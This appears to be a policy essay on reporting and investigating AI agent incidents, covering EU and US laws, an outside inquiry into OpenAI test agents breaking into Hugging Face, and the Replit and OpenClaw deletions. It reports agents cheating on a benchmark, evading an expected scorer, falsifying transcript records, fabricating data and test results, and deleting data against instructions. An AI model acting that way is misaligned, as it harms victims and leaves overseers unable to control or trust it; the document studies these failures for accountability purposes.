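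New York's shorter deadline makes early warning more likely but a reliable explanation less likely. The NTSB took 20 months to complete its report on the Tempe crash. Within 72 hours, a developer can usually say what it has observed and switched off, but its explanation of the cause may be little more than a guess. A report filed at that stage is most useful if the authority responds by securing evidence.

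### What is a control incident?

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current official term for AI. The practices are voluntary and add no legal duty to report, but they define a type of event that the laws above cover only in part.

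National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes a definition of an "SI control incident", which occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any attacker directed the agent to take it. The definition doesn't require harm, so an agent that copies itself to an outside server has caused a control incident even if someone deletes the copy a minute later.

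The practices count actions as instructed if they result from a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. EchoLeak would therefore not qualify, because the attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot. A TechRadar article by a security company's co-founder, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls this exclusion a blind spot. It probably is one for victims, since data leaks either way, but the distinction helps investigators because an attack and an agent's own departure from its task call for different fixes.

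The definition is difficult to apply because it requires a finding about the cause. In the example of the deleted archive, the deletion was a control incident if the agent ignored the instruction to leave the files alone, but not if an employee had secretly told it to delete them. Someone has to examine the agent's complete inputs to classify the event, so an organisation that reports only confirmed control incidents will fail to report those it logged poorly.

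### What the rules presuppose

The legal duties share an assumption that someone identifiable made or controls the system and has records of it.

| Regime | Person or organisation responsible | Product or use covered | Size or capability threshold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | High-risk system on the EU market or in service | None for the company | The system, its documentation and its logs |
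| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Professional deployer | High-risk system in use | None for the company | Logs under the deployer's control |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Model provider | General-purpose model on the EU market | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Model inputs, outputs and safeguard records |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Frontier model, including one in internal use | Above 10²⁶ training calculations; fines only above $500 million in revenue | Whatever the developer recorded |
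| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Frontier model | Similar model threshold; revenue above $500 million | Whatever the developer recorded |

The AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer include private individuals as well as companies, so they exclude fewer people than they appear to. The Act's limits on products, uses and model size exclude far more people.

The regimes also give little guidance on how to establish facts. Article 73 requires "the necessary investigations" but does not specify how to preserve a context window, how many times to rerun an agent or how to compare rival explanations. The Code calls for a root cause analysis but lets the company choose the method. Two providers could therefore submit equally complete reports on similar incidents, one based on controlled reruns and the other on a model's explanation of its own behaviour.

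Part of the reason is that there is no settled method for a law to adopt. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and other organisations. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports NIST's warning that incident response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants noted that incidents are hard to reproduce, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists better evidence preservation and forensic practices among their recommendations. NIST plans to update its guidance on incident response and look at its guidance on logging. A detailed legal procedure written now might have to change within a year or two, but a law can already require a company to describe its method and keep the evidence others would need to check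 it.

### A private agent defames a stranger

Suppose a man in Dublin runs an agent on his home computer as a hobby, using open-source scaffolding and a model he rents over the internet from a large American vendor. The agent publishes a blog post that falsely accuses a woman he has never met of fraud, and she loses a client. For simplicity, assume everyone knows whose agent it is.

The man probably has no duty to report. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, and Article 2(10) repeats the exemption. He might count as a provider, because that definition has no such exception and assembling a system for one's own use can count as "putting it into service". But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and Annex III does not list writing blog posts as a high-risk use. For the same reason, he would have no duty to report under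 Article 73 or 26(5) even if he ran the agent for his business.

The scaffolding's developers are even less likely to have a duty. The Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on banned practices or transparency (text in Osborne Clarke). It is also doubtful whether scaffolding without a model counts as an AI system.

That leaves the vendor, which must report the post under Article 55 if its model has systemic risk and the post counts as a serious incident. Losing one client is unlikely to amount to serious harm to property. Defamation is mainly a matter of national law, but a lawyer could argue that publishing false personal information breaches EU data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. If that argument succeeded, a vendor that had signed the Code would have 15 days to report after learning of its model's involvement.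 The vendor might not learn of that involvement unless the woman complained, because a request to write a critical article about someone can look ordinary in a log.

California's law would not require anyone to report the post. The vendor is probably a frontier developer, but the post has not killed or injured anyone, caused a catastrophe or shown that the model deceived the company that trained it. The woman could submit a report as a member of the public, but the event would not qualify. New York's law, once in force, is aimed at similarly grave events. Under the American practices, the post might count as a control incident if the agent wrote it against the man's instructions, but the practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents.

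The vendor is the only party that arguably has a duty to report the post. The woman can still ask the website to remove the post or sue for defamation, and a court may order the man to disclose his records. She would have to start and pay for that process herself, and the vendor might keep its copy of the logs for no more than 30 days.

If a company's hiring system had rejected her because of the same false accusation, she would be in a better position. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the provider of a newly marketed system would have to keep the system's logs. The provider would also have to report and investigate the rejection if it breached her fundamental rights. Her loss could be the same in both cases, but the legal duties depend on the type of system and who was using it.

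### The case for thresholds

There are good reasons not to make the man in Dublin file a report. Personal agents often make mistakes, and most of them, such as a badly worded email or a duplicate restaurant booking, affect nobody else. A universal duty to report would be almost impossible to enforce and would require people to send the government details of their private lives. It would also make the few urgent reports harder to find. An authority with a small staff can reasonably prioritize a stolen model or a power failure over a defamatory blog post.

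*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review that favours structured reporting of near misses, acknowledges that compliance requires expertise and infrastructure for protected logs, independent evaluations and careful reports. If only the largest laboratories could meet the standard, smaller research teams would be less able to find and share dangerous failures. The article suggests common templates and narrowly scoped rules to keep the burden proportionate.

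Thresholds based on computing power or revenue are also easy to check. A company knows roughly how much computation it used for training and how much money it earned, but it may not know how dangerous its model is. These thresholds are reasonable proxies for the ability to cause a catastrophe but poor ones for harm to one person, since a model far below either threshold can write a convincing lie. Many small harms can also add up even if none crosses a threshold. Voluntary reports from the public, which Dixon and Frase support alongside mandatory ones, could reveal such patterns, but there would be many more reports to sort through.

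The laws could separate the duty to report from the duty to preserve evidence. They could require a vendor that receives a credible complaint about an agent to keep the relevant account's logs for six months, even if the event was too minor to report. In the example, the vendor would have to copy a few days of one account's records, and a court could decide later whether the woman was entitled to see them.

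## Who investigates when a laboratory's own agents cause the incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had much more to work with than in the Dublin example, because Hugging Face had a security team and OpenAI had detailed activity logs. But OpenAI had also developed the models and run the test, so the company with most of the evidence was the one whose conduct needed examining. No US agency was responsible for finding out why the break-in happened. Instead, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine part of the incident.

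### The break-in from two sides

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can exploit flaws in software. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw to attack a target program and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them apart from each other and from outside systems.

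OpenAI had some warning before agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in an internal system that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, paused several evaluations and replaced the system with a fresh copy. It approved a restart on 7 July. By 8 July agents were using the new copy to exchange messages, and on 11 July hundreds of them joined the attack. Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July.

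Hugging Face could study the intrusion only through its own records, which could show what the intruder had done on its servers. The agents' instructions and reasoning text were in OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The company also contacted the FBI.

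Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Until someone connected the two companies' records, Hugging Face could not explain the intrusion, and OpenAI had not linked its agents' misbehaviour to a victim. The records could be matched because OpenAI had kept its transcripts and was willing to admit what they showed.

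### The terms of the outside inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits. METR took no payment, though Wijk and colleagues accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at usual prices.

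OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed.

The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work freely, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It removed some details of how its main model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. It also allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning text, so the published report paraphrases many of the more than 100 in the private version. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They state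 that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. That account drew partly on the outside inquiry, but Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication or check its claims. The two reports are therefore not fully independent confirmation of each other.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

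The evidence came mainly from a copy of the message board the agents had improvised and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning text. The message board had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Once reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and one million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and checked selected passages themselves.

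GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack were based on it, and the rest used an unreleased model that OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"). Wijk and colleagues found that the analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a change to a private Hugging Face repository with a misleadingly harmless description. The first analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

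The investigators did not catch the analysis agents lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed. One of them wrote on X, in a post that The Code archived, that the team had no strong reason to expect the AI tools to sabotage its work, and that understanding such incidents would probably become harder. Using a model from another company would have reduced the risk of shared biases, though it could still have misread the transcripts.

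In about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 in total, an agent had also tampered with the record of a tool call, so that the transcript showed a command or result that did not match what had happened. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good forgery would be hard to detect. The agents also tried to alter earlier parts of their transcripts, apparently without success.

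The tampering makes a transcript less useful for checking an agent's account of what it did. Wijk and colleagues could at least compare the transcripts with the message board, which many agents had used.

They used the same comparison to check whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They drew 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Gaps in the transcripts reduced the share of activity they could see to a little over 90%. A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty, because even if they had matched every message to an agent, the 95% Wilson interval would extend down to about 96%. The check is still much better evidence of completeness than the company's assurance.

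### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The first reports gave a simple motive. The Decoder, for instance, described the goal as stealing the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning text and reached a different conclusion.

An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs in ExploitGym cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. The benchmark's developers did not intend this. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without attacking the target.

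The agents kept going after they had obtained flags, because the public description of ExploitGym had led them to expect that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. Most of their later work was an attempt to get around this check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

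Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes thousands of agents collaborating on the message board. Wijk and colleagues put the number at roughly 1,200, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They had an analysis agent label the reasons in the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and most of the 100 had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
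|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agent had to choose one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and reasoning text can be misleading. But the general finding does not depend on the exact percentages, because the content of the message board also supports it.

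Prevention depends on the agents' motive. If they had attacked mainly to get answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on keeping answers out of reach. If impossible tasks and an imagined check led to the attack, OpenAI also needs to remove such tasks and give agents an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done.

The reasoning text also suggests that the agents understood the limits of the exercise. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to join. Another, which had earlier found the Hugging Face credentials that helped start the attack, blocked a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it amounted to manipulating a real person. The investigators found almost no sign that agents considered alerting a human.

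Some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior. The explanation is plausible, but the investigators could not test it because the effects of training were outside the scope of their investigation.

### How the findings changed

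The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators began it with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. OpenAI then supplied about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full copy of the board. The first draft warned that the investigators could not draw confident conclusions.

They returned on 5 and 6 August to work on the same data. They learned to reconstruct files and approximate times, and began to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. They also discovered that the transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%.

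For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues learned only then that agents had successfully falsified some of their tool records. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken in the messages for a stage of a project, was part of the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

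If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the published account would have missed the falsified records and much of the coordination. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but it was not obliged to. When the investigators proposed a fuller set of data on 3 August, OpenAI initially chose to continue with the data they already had, saying a complete reconstruction would take too long.

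The final version still had gaps. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They also could not explain why a large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, though they suspect that an outside process ended the runs.

### What METR had asked for

Shortly before the inquiry, METR published its own specification for investigating this kind of incident. According to The Decoder, it has two parts. The first covers the misbehaviour: which models were involved, under what conditions, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is root cause analysis, in which investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular stages of training and judge whether the developer's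 planned fixes would work.

METR wanted independent researchers to lead such investigations or at least review them in depth. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

| METR's specification | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
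| Complete transcripts or environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of message board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Root causes in training | Out of scope |
| Review of the planned fixes | Out of scope |

Not having access to HPIM was a serious limitation, because rerunning a model can change how investigators interpret what it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro broke an explicit instruction to use only one tool, which looked like possible deception. The behaviour disappeared when researchers added an instruction about what to do if the tool failed. In another test, the model Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by copying known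 answers into its solution, but it stopped when it had to record after each step whether it was at risk of doing so. The post attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement.

A similar experiment with HPIM could have tested the explanation for the Hugging Face attack. Investigators could have told some agents that a task might be impossible, told others that nobody would read their transcripts, and compared how often each group cheated. Without the model, they could describe the reasons in the reasoning text but could not find out which of them affected the agents' behavior.

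The inquiry also left out events before and after the period it covered. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. OpenAI described both in a public presentation, but outsiders did not verify its account. The later compromise may be more worrying because it concerns how well a developer can control agents inside its own systems. By 13 July agents had obtained administrator credentials for the package system, and Wijk and colleagues don't know what, if anything, the agents did with them.

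METR had reasons to expect more cases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The Decoder reports that it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a sandbox, inventing results or covering their tracks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the sources of these incidents as public documents, private reports by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. The problem is therefore not confined to one company, but the 44 cases are not enough to tell how common it is.

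### Is access by consent independent?

The sharpest criticism came in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, which announced the findings on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter argued that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and objected that the investigators had neither access to the main model nor permission to ask how the behaviour arose. They also warned that using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts would fail badly if the models were conspiring.

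Another commenter thought the report should not be called independent at all, because OpenAI could redact the text, end the arrangement or decline to invite METR next time. In this commenter's view, OpenAI would get the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. The commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. A third argued that METR should have withdrawn publicly once it became clear that agents had been coordinating before the main period under review.

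Wijk and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and describe OpenAI as forthcoming. On LessWrong, one reader replied to the complaint about missing causes that root causes had been outside the agreed scope, and others noted that OpenAI had twice extended the investigators' access.

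According to the report, OpenAI cited intellectual property for the redactions and lack of time for some of the missing data. It said HPIM was unavailable even to its own researchers because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This was a sensible precaution after the model had taken part in an attack. It also preserved the model as evidence, so supervised access could still be possible.

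The critics are right that the inquiry lacked the independence of a public one. OpenAI chose the questions and dates, supplied the data and made the final decision on what was confidential. There are still reasons to trust the findings. Several of them embarrass OpenAI, the investigators tested whether the data was complete, and they published the terms of the inquiry so that readers could take them into account. The terms affect what the report leaves out more than what it found. It is therefore good evidence of how the attack developed between 7 and 13 July, but its omission of OpenAI's safeguards is not evidence that they were adequate.

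A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argued that Congress could use its existing subpoena power to override METR's confidentiality agreements and obtain material that OpenAI had never shown the investigators. Someone replied that lobbying for this would betray OpenAI's cooperation. Companies may stop offering voluntary access if they expect it to lead to a subpoena. A permanent body with its own powers would avoid that problem because it would not depend on voluntary access.

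### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried a version of this for cyberattacks. In 2021 President Biden signed an executive order calling for review boards modeled on the NTSB, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 with members from government and industry. It could not subpoena evidence, so, like METR, it relied on companies to cooperate.

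The board's review of a 2023 break-in at Microsoft shows that a public body can be critical without subpoena power. Microsoft cooperated but did not control the wording of the report, and the board concluded in 2024 that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board could not establish how the attackers had obtained a crucial digital key, but a subpoena would not have helped, because Microsoft itself did not know.

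In testimony to the U.S. Congress, Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company for small businesses, argued that the board should be "a critical line in our defenses" against Chinese and Russian attacks. But in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications companies. The board was independent of the companies it investigated, but it had no law of its own to protect it from the government it reported to, so a new administration could end its work almost immediately.

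### Three proposals in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed a stronger body, the five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. It would investigate cyberattacks by AI and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

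ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, but would not regulate anyone. The board would also look at near misses, weaknesses that affect whole sectors and breakdowns in government oversight. Organisations and individuals could report near misses voluntarily, and the board would keep those reports anonymous.

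In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the bill to a series of technology outages. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency for civilian cyber defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that a majority of the board would have to vote for each investigation. The board could not enforce rules or assign civil or criminal liability. The bill sets rules for the board's access to information, but the magazine does not mention a subpoena power.

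A draft bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days of becoming law, with some members chosen by the heads of NIST, the Commerce Department and CISA. Its broader remit, "to address artificial intelligence risks", could include harms unrelated to hacking. But addressing risks is a much less specific task than investigating incidents, and the board would need explicit powers to obtain evidence if Congress wanted it to do both.

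None of these proposals appears to have gone beyond its introduction or draft.

### Could these boards have investigated the Hugging Face attack?

The table shows how each model would apply to the July incident. The last row describes a hypothetical AI agency with the powers the NTSB used in Tempe.

| Body | Would the incident qualify? | Could it compel OpenAI to provide evidence? | Who decides what to publish? |
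|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | Yes, by agreement | No | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Probably, if it still existed | No | The board |
| Markey's board | Uncertain | Yes | The board |
| ROOT CAUSE Act board | Probably, after a majority vote | Unclear | The board, with protection for sensitive material |
| AI agency like the NTSB | Yes, if its law covered serious incidents without injuries | Yes | The agency |

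Markey's board has the clearest power to obtain OpenAI's records but might not have been able to use it in this case. SC Media describes the board's scope as attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private platform, and the law might not treat it as critical infrastructure even though many AI developers depend on it. ExecutiveGov describes a broader scope that includes major incidents on other non-federal systems. Congress could settle the matter by covering any serious intrusion that an AI agent carries out without its deployer's authorisation, whoever the victim is.

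The ROOT CAUSE Act fits the victim better, since its board would examine significant cyber incidents that affect American organisations. If the board can't compel evidence, however, OpenAI could again decide which transcripts to provide and which dates to include. The Act's rule against assigning liability could make staff more willing to talk, as the NTSB's does, but it would not help if a company refused to cooperate.

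Both boards deal mainly with cybersecurity. They could investigate an agent that breaks into a company, but probably not one that gives dangerous medical advice or defames a stranger. Some cases on METR's list, such as agents that invent results, would also be hard to classify as cyber incidents. California's reporting law does not fill this gap either.

OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents' activity had disrupted its package system. A near-miss report at that point could have prompted outsiders to ask questions before the restart two days later, but Markey's bill would not have required one. Even a company willing to report near misses might have treated the outage as an internal matter, since it had not yet harmed anyone else.

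A public board would also have to match what the METR inquiry did well. METR's three investigators started work nine days after OpenAI identified its agents, while a board whose members have to vote on each case could take longer. The investigators also knew how to test agents and could use $400,000 worth of computing without a budget request. CISA may not have enough people with those skills, and a companion bill to the ROOT CAUSE Act would create a pilot programme to recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and research institutions. A practical compromise would be for the board to hire groups like METR, set the questions and decide what to publish.

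A subpoena for documents would still not be enough for investigators to find the root cause. They would need to search the training records and run HPIM under controlled conditions, preferably on OpenAI's premises, as Ezell and colleagues suggest for severe incidents. A law could require a developer to preserve any model involved in a serious incident and let investigators test it there. In the meantime, OpenAI could keep HPIM encrypted and off-limits to its ordinary researchers.

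## What is learned when nobody formally investigates?

The Hugging Face attack was serious enough for OpenAI to let outside researchers read its transcripts. Most agent incidents are much smaller, and the public learns about them from whoever chooses to post. In two well-known cases, a Replit agent deleted a company's database and an OpenClaw agent deleted much of a Meta employee's inbox. People knew who had been running each agent, and an explanation of each incident was widely repeated, but nobody has published the records that would confirm either explanation.

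### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to live systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

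The deletion itself is well supported. Lemkin posted about it on X, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Masad's confirmation is good evidence because Replit had the platform's records and the admission was embarrassing.

The agent also wrongly claimed that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin later wrote that the rollback had worked, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback covering database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim at the time.

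Accounts differ on who recovered the data that Replit's AI coding tool deleted. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering it manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a university blog, credits Replit. Both may be describing the same rollback. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) wrongly refers to "permanent data loss".

The agent's false records are harder to interpret. It created about 4,000 fictional users and produced false test results, and the OECD's entry describes the fabricated data as a cover-up. But in Tom's Hardware's day-by-day account, Lemkin complained about made-up data before he discovered the deletion on day nine. If he meant the same records, the agent can't have created them to hide a deletion that hadn't happened yet. The database's timestamps could show which came first, but nobody has published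 them.

One of the two common explanations for the deletion comes from the agent, which produced a statement that it had "panicked" when its queries returned no results. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) warns that such human-like statements can mislead. The agent's answers are also less reliable because Lemkin's question, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", already contained most of the confession.

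The other explanation is that the agent's development work could reach the live database. Masad's list of fixes supports this, since it included automatically separating development from the live database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes an experiment in which agents had to fix a search function during a freeze, in a project whose tests recreated a table in the live database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records stayed intact in all 15 sessions.

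The second result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers designed the control so that even a reckless agent could not cause the harm. The first is more informative because it shows that an agent doing ordinary work can destroy live data if the two databases are connected. It does not show whether Lemkin's agent was running tests, or why it made changes during a freeze.

Nobody outside Replit has checked the agent's commands or whether the freeze instruction was in its context at the time. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) rebuilds the sequence from public reports, with placeholder timestamps and no reasoning text. Masad announced a full post-mortem, but in June 2026 AI Investigations still listed the case as having no published investigation.

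### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

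Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* notes that Yue posted screenshots of the stop messages she had sent. The extent of the damage is less certain. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted "hundreds" of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes only an attempt to delete them.

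The usual explanation is context compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's context window, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue believes that her large inbox triggered compaction and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. The AI Incident Database attributes this explanation to her, but *Replication of Agentic Security Events* repeats it as fact.

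Yue was less certain. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet," she wrote in a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could have this effect. They gave an agent a similar task and instruction, compacted its context after 100,000 tokens, and then told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails afterwards in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had lost the instruction, and in two of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it.

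AI agents often lose instructions in other settings too. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept 53% of safety rules after one round of compaction and 10% after five.

Compaction is therefore a credible explanation, but an overlooked instruction to be proactive could have led to the same deletions. Compaction also doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, since Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. The messages may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

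Five records could have tested these explanations:

- the session transcript and the compaction summary, to see whether compaction came before the first deletion and whether the instruction survived;
- the model vendor's copy of the first request after compaction, which would show everything the model received;
- dated copies of the agent's configuration files, to look for any remaining instruction to be proactive;
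- the times at which the stop messages reached OpenClaw and the model;
- the email provider's log, to establish how many messages the agent deleted or archived.

Yue probably had access to most of these, though she had good reason not to publish a transcript full of private email. If the vendor kept its copy for 30 days, that copy would have disappeared by late March unless someone asked for it.

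### Who fills the gap?

Without an investigator, the explanation comes from people who each have part of the evidence and their own reasons for speaking.

| Source | Access | Incentive | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User or deployer (Lemkin, Yue) | The conversation, the settings and the damage | To warn others and get help, without looking careless | The first account, and in Yue's case the main explanation |
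| Vendor's executives (Masad) | Platform logs and code | To reassure customers and limit liability | Confirmation and a list of fixes |
| Journalists | Posts, interviews and public documentation | To publish a striking story quickly | A check of the rollback claim |
| Security researchers | Public reports and current models | To publish a new result or promote a method | Tests of whether a suspected cause could produce the harm |

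Replit had the best evidence about the failure and a stake in how people understood it. A company can announce that it has fixed a design flaw such as a shared database, but an agent that disregards a freeze raises doubts about the whole product. Both problems may have contributed. Yue ran OpenClaw on her own computer, so no company had equivalent platform logs.

Press coverage can make an account look better confirmed than it is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists five reports on the Replit case, but they appear to rely mainly on the same two sources, Lemkin's posts and Masad's response.

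### Monitoring public posts for scheming

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried to find incidents that never reach the news. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of its developers or users. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, included a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a shared conversation.

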